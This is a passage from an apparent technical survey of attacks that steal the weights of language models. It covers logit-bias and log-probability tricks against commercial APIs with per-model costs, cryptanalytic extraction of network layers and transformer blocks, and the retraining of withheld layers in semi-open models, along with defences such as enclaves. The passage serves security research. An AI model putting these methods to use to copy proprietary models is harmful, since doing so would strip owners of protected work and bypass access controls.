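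Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of BERT, using services that return log-probabilities. With the public encoder unchanged, 769 queries to a sentiment classifier with a hidden width of 768 produced a copy that agreed with it on every test input. For a three-class classifier, the number of queries needed was about twice the hidden width. Ordinary sentences from the task worked well as queries, so screening for strange inputs would not detect them.

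Freezing the public encoder makes the withheld layer easier to recover but the model less accurate. Fine-tuning the encoder instead raised the larger sentiment classifier's accuracy from 75% to 91%, and accuracy on the three-class task from 43% to 83%. But after fine-tuning, the public encoder's hidden states only approximate those of the model's own encoder. At the highest learning rate tested, the solved copy's agreement with the original fell to 83% on sentiment and to 44% on the three-class task, where guessing would give 33%.

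To reduce this error, they first trained a copy of the encoder on the model's replies, then used its hidden states to solve for the last layer again. With a tenth as many queries as there were examples in the original training set, the solved layer matched or beat the trained one's accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. The gains were at most about three percentage points but required no new queries. With fewer queries, the extra step usually made the copied model worse, probably because its encoder still differed too much from the real one.

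### The last layer of a fully secret model

Carlini and colleagues attacked models whose hidden states the adversary cannot compute. Their method relies on the logit vector being longer than the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Every logit vector then has the form (a, b, a + b). These vectors have three entries but all lie in one plane, whose dimension, two, is the hidden width.

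To find this dimension in a real model, the attacker collects logit vectors for many random prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix Q. This matrix equals W times a matrix of unknown hidden states, so it has at most as many independent directions as the hidden state has entries. Singular value decomposition then factors it:

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

Here U and V contain perpendicular directions, and the numbers in Σ, the singular values, measure how much the replies vary along each. In exact arithmetic, the singular values beyond the hidden width would be zero. Rounding makes them tiny instead, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in the values. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of large singular values grew with the number of queries but stopped at 2,048, the model's true hidden width.

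The method estimated the widths of six open models and was off by at most one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation gives the last layer, because U · Σ = W · G for some unknown square matrix G. The logits cannot reveal G, since secret lower layers could always cancel it:

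(W · G)(G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

Once Carlini and colleagues had fitted the best G, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. In principle, part of the ambiguity in G can be removed. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that modern transformers normalise the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. This rules out maps that would change the length, leaving an unknown rotation. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for narrowing G down to a rotation, and for a model with a width of 2,048, a rotation still has about two million unknown numbers.

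No commercial service the researchers knew of returned all the logits, but several returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias pushes unlikely tokens into the returned list. Subtracting a reference token's log-probability from theirs cancels the softmax's normalising term, and removing the known bias leaves the difference between the original logits. If each query returns five tokens, one of them the reference, it gives four such differences, so recovering the full logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries.

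Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, and estimated the cost for the others.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
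| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it, because the researchers could still recover logits by adjusting the biases and watching which token ranked first. This took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the original number. The researchers suggested barring customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same request, or replacing biases with a list of banned tokens. An owner could also disguise the width by adding dummy columns to W and feeding them random noise, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

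In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack below the last layer. Two years later, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* still treats extending it to the layer underneath as the hard question.

### Why public neighbours remove the unknown map

The matrix G is unknown only because the layers that could cancel it are secret. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a different set of lower layers halves the first entry of every hidden state. The two inputs now produce (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the weights (4, 3) give logits of 2 and 5, just as (2, 3) did before. An adversary who sees only the logits cannot distinguish the two versions. If the adversary also has the lower layers, they can compute the actual hidden states, (1, 0) and (1, 1), which rule out (4, 3).

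The same check works at full size. If an adversary has extracted W · G and later obtains the lower layers, they can determine every entry of G from a number of independent hidden states equal to the model's width. If instead the last layer W is public and the part beneath it is secret, the adversary can solve z = Wh for h, because W has many more rows than columns. This gives them the secret part's output in its true coordinates.

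For a missing middle layer, the public layer below fixes the coordinates of the input and the public layer above fixes those of the output. The weights are then ambiguous only in ways internal to the missing layer, such as the order of its hidden units. But the adversary still needs the layer's output to solve for the weights. If other transformer layers lie between the missing layer and the logits, the adversary knows how they work but would have to run them backwards to recover that output, which is hard because they are not linear.

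### How deep exact methods reach in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is not linear, but it is linear in pieces, and the places where the pieces meet reveal its weights. Take the earlier two-unit network:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 1·ReLU(4 − x)

The output's slope is −1 below x = 1, 5 between 1 and 4, and 6 above 4. Each bend is a critical point, an input value at which some unit switches on or off. At x = 1 the slope rises by 6, the product of the first unit's input weight, 2, and its output weight, 3. A real network has many inputs, and the adversary measures the change in slope along each one. The ratios between these changes give the unit's input weights up to a common factor. Cryptanalysts call the weights in this form the unit's signature.

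The signature doesn't show on which side of the bend the unit is active. At x = 4 the slope rises by 1, so either ReLU(4 − x) is switching off or ReLU(x − 4) is switching on. The expressions inside the two ReLUs differ only in sign, and the adversary has to determine this sign for every unit before computing the layer's outputs, which are the inputs for attacking the next layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this two-step attack in 2020. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recounts that it extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries. But it found the signs by trying combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with every extra unit. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a method whose running time grows polynomially. They reported success on a network with eight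 hidden layers of 256 units, or 1.2 million weights, but their experiments started from correct signatures. Foerster and colleagues then found that signatures were the main bottleneck, and that in practice neither their attack nor the 2020 one got past the third layer.

Liu and colleagues identified two reasons. At any input, many units in the preceding layer are off, so a single critical point reveals nothing about the weights attached to them. Bends caused by deeper layers can also look like bends in the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues combined critical points from more regions and filtered out the misleading ones, and were the first to fully extract networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight units.

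For the CIFAR-10 version, this took about 19.5 hours and 930 million queries. The attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but this overstates its success in later layers because about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer. From the third hidden layer to the eighth, it recovered between 90% and 95%. Only 73% of inputs could be processed without any of the missing weights. Current methods can't recover some of these weights with any number of queries, because every critical point of one unit lies where the unit feeding it is off. On a digit classifier with 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

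Another of their experiments more closely resembles an attack on a partly withheld model. They attacked each layer of the 16-unit network separately, treating all earlier layers as known, and recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every layer after the third. The full attack, which relied on an imperfect reconstruction of the earlier layers, recovered 76% in the seventh layer. An adversary who has the true bottom layers avoids accumulating errors from reconstructing them.

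Research in 2026 has relaxed some of the attack's requirements. *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers all the signs in polynomial time from a network that returns only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) gives a complete attack that needs only labels and finds the signs efficiently. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a defence that makes units' weights more similar during training so that their signatures are hard to tell apart.

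Deep layers are still hard to recover, even for attackers with unusual privileges. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with access to gradients, hidden states and some information about the true weights. In the deepest hidden layer of the paper's largest synthetic network, the attack recovered no units when the activation function was ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It recovered 51 to 57 units with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead.

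### Blocks inside a transformer

Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why these methods don't carry over to language models. Text comes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't change an input slightly and measure the slope. The activation functions are usually smooth, with no sharp bends. Attention and normalisation add operations that the attacks weren't designed to handle. Production models are far larger than any network attacked this way, and their outputs have limited precision.

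In 2026 several groups set aside the token problem and studied single components, assuming that the attacker could feed in any vectors and read the result. An attacker sometimes has this access to a partly withheld model, but not to a black-box service.

A single attention head is easy to recover from its inputs and outputs. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, consider a head that outputs a single number. It has a vector v that assigns each token a value and a matrix M that combines the query and key matrices. A token on its own receives all the attention, so v can be found from single-token inputs. With two tokens, the output shows how the attention was divided between them. Suppose tokens are single numbers and the input 1 gives 4, so v = 4. The tokens in the input (2, 1) then have values 8 and 4. If the output is 7, three quarters of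 the way from 4 to 8, the first token received 75% of the attention. Its score therefore exceeds the other's by log(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10, which in this case equals M. For tokens with d entries, about d² queries give enough linear equations to find the whole matrix.

Several heads are harder to recover than one because the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. Two heads with the same M are indistinguishable from one head with their values added together. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proves that once such heads are merged, the layer's inputs and outputs determine the remaining heads uniquely, apart from their order. Its method recovers H heads from 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. With eight heads and d = 128, it found 132,096 numbers from 524,273 queries, but the replies had to be accurate to 180 digits because the calculation magnifies small errors.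 When the replies were rounded to ordinary 64-bit numbers, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 trials with two heads and d = 3, in one of 100 with four heads, and in none with eight.

Feed-forward blocks have proved more tractable. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attack the gated version common in current language models, in which each hidden unit multiplies two transformed copies of its input. With a single number as input, one unit computes

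f(x) = c·x·silu(g·x), where silu(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2)

Here g is the gate weight, and c combines the unit's other two weights. The attacker queries x and −x and compares the replies:

f(x) + f(−x) = c·g·x²

f(x) − f(−x) = c·g·x²·tanh(g·x/2)

Changing the sign of g reverses the sign of the sum but doesn't change the difference. Measuring the difference at several sizes of x therefore gives c and the size of g, and the sum gives the sign of g. In a full block, the attacker must first separate thousands of units. Shi and Fu do this by measuring how the output curves in different directions.

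On six blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, each with 3,072 hidden units, the typical error of the reconstructed output was below 0.001%. These tests covered all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs, and took up to 28.5 million queries per block. For a complete block of Gemma-3-1B, the typical error was 0.49%. Both tests ran the models in 64-bit arithmetic. When a Qwen block ran in the 16-bit format that such models normally use, the error rose to 4.6% on a smaller version of the problem. Only about 2% of the recovered weights matched exactly, so the result was a fairly good functional copy but not an exact recovery. Shi and Fu say that nobody has shown how to obtain a block's inputs and outputs from a complete model's final answers.

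### One layer under encryption

In at least one design, the adversary gets those inputs and outputs as a normal part of using the service. ConcreteML, an open-source library for computing on encrypted data, includes an example in which the user runs almost all of GPT-2 Small locally and the server keeps one attention head. The user encrypts the hidden states and sends them to the server, which uses fully homomorphic encryption to compute the head's output without decrypting anything. The user decrypts the output and continues the calculation. Fully homomorphic encryption is so slow that running the whole model this way would be impractical.

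The encryption hides the user's text from the server, but it doesn't hide the server's weights from the user, who chooses the inputs and can decrypt the outputs. The user therefore has a kind of access that a black-box attacker on a transformer lacks.

Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, sent random vectors to the withheld head and trained a replacement to reproduce its replies. With 50,000 queries the mean squared error fell to 0.0018, an error they attribute to the rounding that encrypted arithmetic requires. With 1,000 queries it was 0.0020. It isn't surprising that so few queries worked almost as well, because the head has only about 147,000 weights (three matrices of 768 by 64), while 1,000 replies contain 512,000 numbers (512 for each eight-token input).

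Different query and key matrices can have the same product, so a low output error does not establish that the exact weights were recovered, which is how Folkerts and Tsoutsos describe the result. The distinction hardly matters for running the model. The head's value matrix can be recovered without training. If all eight tokens are identical, the output depends only on that matrix, however the head divides its attention. Rounding aside, 768 independent tokens would be enough to solve for it with the same linear algebra that recovers a secret final layer.

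The encryption also makes the weights harder to defend. A server that can't read its queries can't easily tell random vectors from real hidden states, and any filter would have to run on encrypted data. Folkerts and Tsoutsos recommend keeping several consecutive layers on the server, with the normalisation steps between them, so that the user no longer sees the input and output of each layer. This makes the withheld function harder to fit, but it requires more of the slow encrypted computation that the split was meant to avoid.

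## Retraining the withheld layers around the public ones

An adversary who can't solve for the withheld layers can instead make a functional copy of the model by training replacements that work with the public layers. Huang and colleagues tested this attack on language models with up to 70 billion weights while looking for the fewest layers an owner would have to hide. They called the resulting design SCARA in an early version of their work, *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, and SOLID in a later one.

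### The attack and its results

The adversary sends questions to the full model, collects the answers, and puts randomly initialized layers of the right shape in place of the withheld ones. The adversary can then train either every layer, including the public ones, or only the replacements on those answers. Alternatively, the adversary records the hidden states that the withheld module produces and trains a replacement to reproduce them.

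Huang and colleagues attacked five models: Phi-1.5, Phi-2, Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-70B. The smallest, Phi-1.5, has 1.3 billion weights. Their standard attack set had 51,000 examples. Half came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and half from practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Larger sets, with up to 500,000 examples, added conversations, maths problems and more instructions. They then tested the rebuilt models on sixteen benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, coding, maths and general ability.

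The results depended heavily on which layer was withheld. When only the last of Llama2-7B's 32 layers was withheld and the attack retrained the whole model, the average recovery ratio was 86.5%. When only the first was withheld, it was 25.3%, about the same as the 25.9% when every layer was withheld. With 500,000 examples, the ratio rose to 96.9% for the last layer but only to 25.8% for the first.

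The other ways of training made little difference. On Llama2-70B, training only the replacements gave 22.6% with the bottom layers withheld and 78.1% with the top layer withheld. Imitating the hidden states gave 22.4% and 77.4%.

These Llama2-70B figures compare withholding two of the model's 80 layers at the bottom with withholding one at the top. The results table lists the bottom two as 2.5% of the weights, which must be right, although the text gives 1.25%, the share of a single layer. The contrast between bottom and top does not depend on the different number of layers. In a separate test that withheld two layers in each case, the ratio was 21.7% for the bottom two and 74.9% for the top two.

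### A ratio of 25% is what guessing achieves

Half of the benchmarks are multiple choice. In PIQA, for example, the model picks which of two ways of doing an everyday task makes sense. Guessing scores 50% and the original Llama2-7B scores 76.7%, so guessing has a recovery ratio of 65%. On MMLU, which has four options per question, guessing scores 25% and the original scores 45.8%, a ratio of 55%.

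Repeating this for all eight multiple-choice tests, and counting zero for the others, gives an average of 25.7% for Llama2-7B and 23.0% for Llama2-70B. The attacks on the bottom layers therefore recovered essentially nothing. For example, the copy of Llama2-7B without the original first layer scored 49.6% on PIQA, 24.3% on MMLU, and zero on both coding tests and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

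The ratios for the partly and fully withheld models match because both attacks failed completely, so they can't show which model would be harder to recover with more effort. This limits Huang and colleagues' conclusion that hiding one well-chosen layer protects about as well as hiding all of them.

The top-layer result, by contrast, is not a product of guessing. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, correct for chance like this:

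corrected ratio = (copy's score − chance) ÷ (original's score − chance)

The correction can greatly lower the ratio. When they removed two of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, the model kept 76% of its original MMLU score, but its corrected ratio was −5%. The same formula still gives an average of about 85% for Huang and colleagues' scores from a copy of Llama2-7B missing its 31st layer.

Benchmarks can also miss early progress. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model with 1.7 billion weights that had a respectable perplexity of 18.2 on Wikipedia text but scored only 24.7% on MMLU and 2.7% on GSM8K. Measuring perplexity would have shown whether the failed copies were improving. They were probably still far from working, though, because they also scored at chance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible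 endings to short passages, while Sakamoto and colleagues' model scored 54%.

### Between the first layer and the last

Huang and colleagues also withheld individual layers throughout Llama2-7B. For these tests they divided the copy's average score by the original's average score, instead of averaging the separate ratios. On this measure, guessing scores about 31%.

| Withheld from Llama2-7B | Average recovery ratio | MMLU score | TriviaQA score | GSM8K score |
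|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | 100% | 45.8 | 57.2 | 20.2 |
| 1st layer | 30.8% | 24.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 17th layer | 36.9% | 43.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 21st layer | 51.0% | 49.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| 25th layer | 68.9% | 49.7 | 15.7 | 0.8 |
| 29th layer | 80.3% | 50.8 | 33.2 | 6.9 |
| 31st layer | 86.2% | 50.6 | 42.3 | 15.8 |
| Every layer | 31.4% | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Below the 17th layer, every gap tested left the ratio between 29.5% and 32%. Above it, recovery improved steadily, but some abilities returned much earlier than others. With the 25th layer withheld, the copy beat the original on MMLU but lost most of the original's performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and nearly all of it on GSM8K. The MMLU result is unsurprising, since half of the attack set was MMLU practice questions. The average ratio therefore overstates how useful the copy would be to someone who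 wanted the original's knowledge or maths ability.

Huang and colleagues call the depth at which recovery begins to succeed the transition layer. They put it at the 14th layer in Llama2-7B and the 24th in Mistral-7B. In Phi-2 it comes almost immediately. Recovery was 29% with the first two layers withheld and 56% with the next two withheld instead. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, the middle layers were the hardest to replace.

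The first layer was also much easier to replace when part of it was public. The recovery ratio was 85% with only its key matrix withheld, 56% with all four attention matrices withheld, and 29% with the whole layer withheld. Even an adversary missing about 160 million of the layer's 200 million weights reached 55%. An attacker who steals part of a critical layer may therefore gain much more than one who steals none of it.

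Attacking every possible gap takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues proposed a metric to predict the results. This metric, distillation difficulty, is the model's average loss with random weights in the gap, before any training. On four models, its correlation with the average recovery ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. On OPT-350M it was only −0.33.

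Llama2-7B had a loss of 11.1 with its first layer randomized, 10.4 with its 17th randomized, and 3.1 with its 31st randomized. Giving every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability produces a loss of 10.4, so a single random layer in the lower half made the model useless at predicting text. The metric measures only the attack's starting point, so it can identify the gaps that a short training run will close, but not how long a run the others need.

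### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support these results with a theorem about a simplified transformer, whose layers compute

X′ = X + softmax(XQ(XK)ᵀ ÷ (√d · ‖X‖²)) · X

X has one row for each token, Q and K are the query and key matrices, and d is their width. Each layer adds to every token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, which makes the vectors more alike. In the proof, the part that all tokens share doubles at each layer, while the differences between them grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. If β is 0.5, then after 32 layers the differences, relative to the shared part, are at most a ten-thousandth of their original size. In an infinitely deep network, these relative differences vanish and every token ends up with the same vector.

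The theorem supposes that the adversary has recovered one layer imperfectly and has every other layer exactly right. If the layer's position, as a fraction of the network's depth, is below

α* = log₂(2 ÷ (1 + β))

then the copy's output collapses in this way for almost every set of wrong weights. Above α*, there are networks and inputs for which it does not collapse. With β = 0.5, the threshold is about 41% of the way up.

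Unlike the model in the theorem, real models have a finite number of layers, and those layers include feed-forward blocks. The phrase "almost every" also assumes the recovered weights are drawn at random, but training steers them towards values that work. In the main attack, training also adjusts the public layers, which can compensate for errors in the replacement.

A more serious problem is that, by the proof's growth rates, the intact network collapses too, unless the tokens' vectors average exactly to zero. In that special case, an early error can introduce a small component shared by all the tokens, which later layers then double until it dominates. But there is no reason to expect hidden states in a real model to average to zero, so on ordinary inputs the wrong layer isn't the cause of the collapse, and the theorem doesn't distinguish a damaged network from an intact one.

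One of Huang and colleagues' experiments also runs counter to the theorem, which concerns errors in the query and key matrices. When they withheld only those two matrices from the first layer of Llama2-7B, the attack reached a recovery ratio of 86%. The evidence that bottom layers are harder to replace is therefore experimental.

### How small the attack was

The experiments used very little data. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the standard set held no more than 26 million tokens and the largest no more than 256 million. Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, nearly 8,000 times the size of the largest set. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues made five passes over the standard set, which took less than 0.01% of the pre-training compute. In terms of the cost ratio, the experiments tested the first layer's protection only against an adversary using less than a ten-thousandth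 of the original compute, or perhaps a little more with the larger sets.

The training settings were also better suited to adjusting a finished model than to training a layer from scratch. Five passes in batches of 128 make about 2,000 updates. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, and that rate started at 0.00002 and declined. A weight could therefore move by about 0.02 in total, roughly the size of a typical random starting value. Sakamoto and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher when they trained replacement blocks.

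This doesn't explain why imitating the hidden states failed too. That version of the attack used a higher learning rate and 30 passes over the data. It also had enough information, since 26 million hidden states with 4,096 entries each contain over 100 billion numbers, and the first layer has only 200 million weights. In a related task, Sakamoto and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block in Qwen3-0.6B with a different kind of network, and trained each network only to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaced. The modified model scored 40.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 47.3% for the original. Something other than a shortage of information must have made Huang and colleagues' version fail, but their results don't show what.

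It is also unclear how much the attacks relied on the original model. Huang and colleagues describe the attacker as collecting that model's answers. But Alpaca and the MMLU practice questions come with answers, and the appendix on the attack data does not mention replacing them. If the training used the published answers, an attacker could have filled the top-layer gap without querying the original model.

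### What pruning shows about repair

Developers often remove layers from their own models to make them smaller and faster. This is called depth pruning, and the short retraining run that usually follows is called healing. A well-known method from Gromov and colleagues (2024) removes a run of consecutive layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as its input, then heals the model on generic text.

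Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four models to find the best layers to remove. Skipping the best eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, with no retraining, raised its perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6 and its loss from 2.6 to 3.5. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B, which also has 32 layers, had a loss of 10.4 with one random layer in the 17th position. The models and test texts differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

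A more likely reason is that skipping a layer only omits its correction to the hidden state, whereas a random layer adds noise that the layers above were not trained to handle. An adversary missing middle layers would do better to start by skipping them or by using replacements that initially add nothing, as Sakamoto and colleagues did for their new blocks. They could also start with an average of the neighbouring layers, as Blagoev and colleagues did for lost stages. The low recovery ratios for Llama2-7B's lower-middle layers may therefore be due more to the random start than to the layers themselves.

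The very first layers are different. Su and colleagues call a pair of adjacent layers critical if removing only that pair more than doubles perplexity. Three of the 16 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B are critical, as are four of the 14 in Qwen3-1.7B, and in all four models the critical pairs are usually the first ones. Every optimal choice of pairs to remove keeps the critical ones. Dhoka and colleagues likewise never remove the first layer. These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' view that the bottom layers matter most, but they don't show how hard those layers would be to rebuild, because people who prune models keep them.

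Repair can take little compute if the right layers are missing. One method that Su and colleagues tested replaces a run of missing layers with a single matrix, which it fits by least squares and folds into the last layer before the gap. When the eight missing layers were the best choice for this repair, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 22.2. The matrix works best when the missing layers are consecutive, which would suit a thief who lacks one block of a model. But fitting it requires hidden states recorded from the intact model on both sides of the gap, and an adversary who sees only final answers doesn't have the ones from after the gap. The method also can't fill a gap that begins at the first layer, because there is no earlier layer to fold the matrix into.

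Dhoka and colleagues repaired a two-layer gap in Llama-3.2-1B by training on a million tokens, mostly the intact model's own answers. Across six abilities, the pruned model kept an average of 35% of the original's scores before the repair and about 83% after it, counting any score above the original's as 100%. Neither average corrects for guessing, and the training data resembled the tests. Maths recovered slowly, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Even so, this training achieved far more than training on 26 million tokens did for a model missing its first layer.

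The developer has advantages that an adversary usually lacks. They choose which layers to remove, and they can record every hidden state and output of the intact model during the repair. They can also accept a smaller, somewhat weaker model, which an adversary trying to match the original might not want. The choice of layers matters more when more of them are removed. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared two ways of choosing layers to remove from Llama-3-8B. After healing, the two worked about equally well when a quarter of the model was removed, but the better one kept its advantage when half was removed.

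### What a larger budget could buy

Nvidia's Minitron project shows roughly how much retraining it can take to repair much larger losses. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports cutting Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size and retraining it on 94 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the original. One version lost whole layers, while the other kept every layer but made them narrower, and scored better. A larger project in the same paper used 380 billion tokens. The earlier *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that each additional model made this way needed 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch.

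The 94 billion tokens exclude an initial phase of about 100 billion tokens, in which Nvidia adapted the original model to the new training text. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that the whole process would take between 2.3 and 7.5 days on about 256 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or roughly 14,000 to 46,000 processor-hours. Most hobbyists could not obtain that much processor time, but a company or a government could.

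Some of this success comes from the new training rather than the inherited weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues (*Small LLMs*, 2026) separated the two by training models of the same size from pruned and from random weights. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its layers, and trained the rest on another 50 billion. The pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight benchmarks. A model of the same shape that started from random weights reached 60.7% with 50 billion tokens and 66.2% with 250 billion.

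For someone who held only those 16 layers, the head start therefore replaced some training, but less than 200 billion tokens of it. A model trained on trillions of tokens might give a larger head start. The head start shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more layers, and had nearly vanished when only two of the original 32 remained. Removing half of the individual weights throughout the model, instead of half of the layers, left a better starting point, and the best such model reached 68.1%. A thief with half of the weights, scattered through the model, may be better off than one with half of the layers, though in these experiments the remaining weights were chosen for their importance.

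Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple ran the closest test of a well-funded reconstruction while studying how to publish a model that outsiders can run but can't fine-tune without a lot of compute. Their method replaces each feed-forward block with a long chain of thin layers that computes nearly the same thing but takes a lot of compute to train. To test it, they simulated an attacker who copies all the other weights and retrains every feed-forward block in its ordinary form, starting from random weights. This attacker resembles an adversary who lacks all of a model's feed-forward blocks but can observe each one's inputs and outputs.

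For Qwen3-0.6B, the run that reached the best range of results with the least compute took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. That is about a fifth of a compute-optimal training budget, meaning the budget that gets the most out of a given amount of compute for a model of that size. Most of the operations were for 300,000 steps of distillation from the locked model, covering about 2.5 billion tokens. Perplexity was still falling at the largest budget in this set of runs, so recovery was incomplete.

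If reconstruction cost a fifth as much as the original training, the owner would have real protection, but that ratio is probably too high for models trained as developers train them today. Developers often train small models on far more data than the compute-optimal amount because this makes the models better. The usual rule of thumb for the compute-optimal amount is about 20 tokens per weight, while Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900. The same reconstruction would cost a tiny fraction as much as a training run like that.

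The attacker's choice of training text had a modest effect. In longer distillation-only runs, training on the text that Sakamoto and colleagues used to lock the model gave a perplexity of 15.2, compared with 15.7 and 16.1 for two versions of a public web collection. The locked model scored 14.9 on text from the original collection. Wang and colleagues' failed distillation of Llama-3-8B also started from random feed-forward weights. Their model was much larger and their attacker had less access, but Sakamoto and colleagues' result shows that random feed-forward weights don't by themselves rule out recovery.

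One per cent of Llama2-7B's pre-training compute is enough to train on 20 billion tokens, about 150 times as many as the standard attack processed. With that much compute, an adversary could plausibly build a good functional copy of a model with a few middle or top layers withheld. They might not need the full model's answers, since they could train the replacement layers to predict the next token in public text. Copying the original's particular behaviour would be harder without those answers, unless the public layers already accounted for most of it.

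A missing first layer is harder to judge. Sakamoto and colleagues' attacker relearned the feed-forward block in the first layer, as well as those in all the others, but had the original attention weights and could observe the hidden states around the missing block. If the private model began as a public checkpoint, an adversary could start from that checkpoint's first layer instead of random weights.

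No published experiment seems to have tested how well withholding the first layer holds up against a serious attack. Sakamoto and colleagues did not measure the recovery of only some layers. A serious test would withhold the first layer of a model with at least seven billion weights and train replacements on 100 million to tens of billions of tokens, using a suitable learning rate and initial weights that do not send too much noise to the upper layers. It would track perplexity and benchmark scores corrected for guessing, and compare the results with a model trained from scratch with the same compute. Repeating the test with the gap in the middle of the model would show whether the first layer stays harder to replace as the number of training tokens grows, or only takes longer to begin recovering.

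## Private models built on a public checkpoint

Huang and colleagues put random weights in each gap before they trained a replacement. An adversary can often start much closer to the answer, because many private models began as a public base checkpoint that the owner fine-tuned. Each matrix of such a model has the form

W_private = W_base + Δ

Anyone can download W_base, so only the change Δ from fine-tuning is secret, and it is usually small. For example, a unit might have the weights (4.1, 2.9) in the base checkpoint and (4, 3) in the private model. An adversary who uses the base weights without any training is off by about 3% of the private vector's length. Spectral DeTuning used the same relationship in reverse to recover a secret base model from its published fine-tunes.

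Anyone can get the general abilities of a public base checkpoint for free. A reconstruction of a private model built on that checkpoint therefore counts as a successful theft only if it does the private task better than the base checkpoint would after training on the same few examples.

### Why only part of the model goes into the enclave

Researchers have studied this case mainly in models that run on a customer's phone or computer, where the model's owner relies on a secure enclave. These enclaves are small, typically 128 megabytes on Intel's processors for personal computers and 16 to 64 megabytes for Arm's TrustZone, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026). One matrix from one of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers takes up 112 megabytes. Enclaves on servers can hold gigabytes, but most still run on general-purpose processors.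 Zhang and colleagues put enclaves at about 30 times slower than graphics processors for this work.

Recent server hardware removes much of the problem in data centres. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that enclave mode on Nvidia's Hopper graphics processors adds less than 7% overhead to most language-model queries. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection covers the weights in the graphics processor's memory and on the links between processors, so an owner can shield the whole model. Customers' own machines rarely have this hardware. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer card without enclave support. Customers who own the machine may also tamper with it, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that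 enclaves are not designed to be secure against physical tampering. The attacks below need no such tampering, and all assume that the enclave works perfectly.

### What the exposed layers give away

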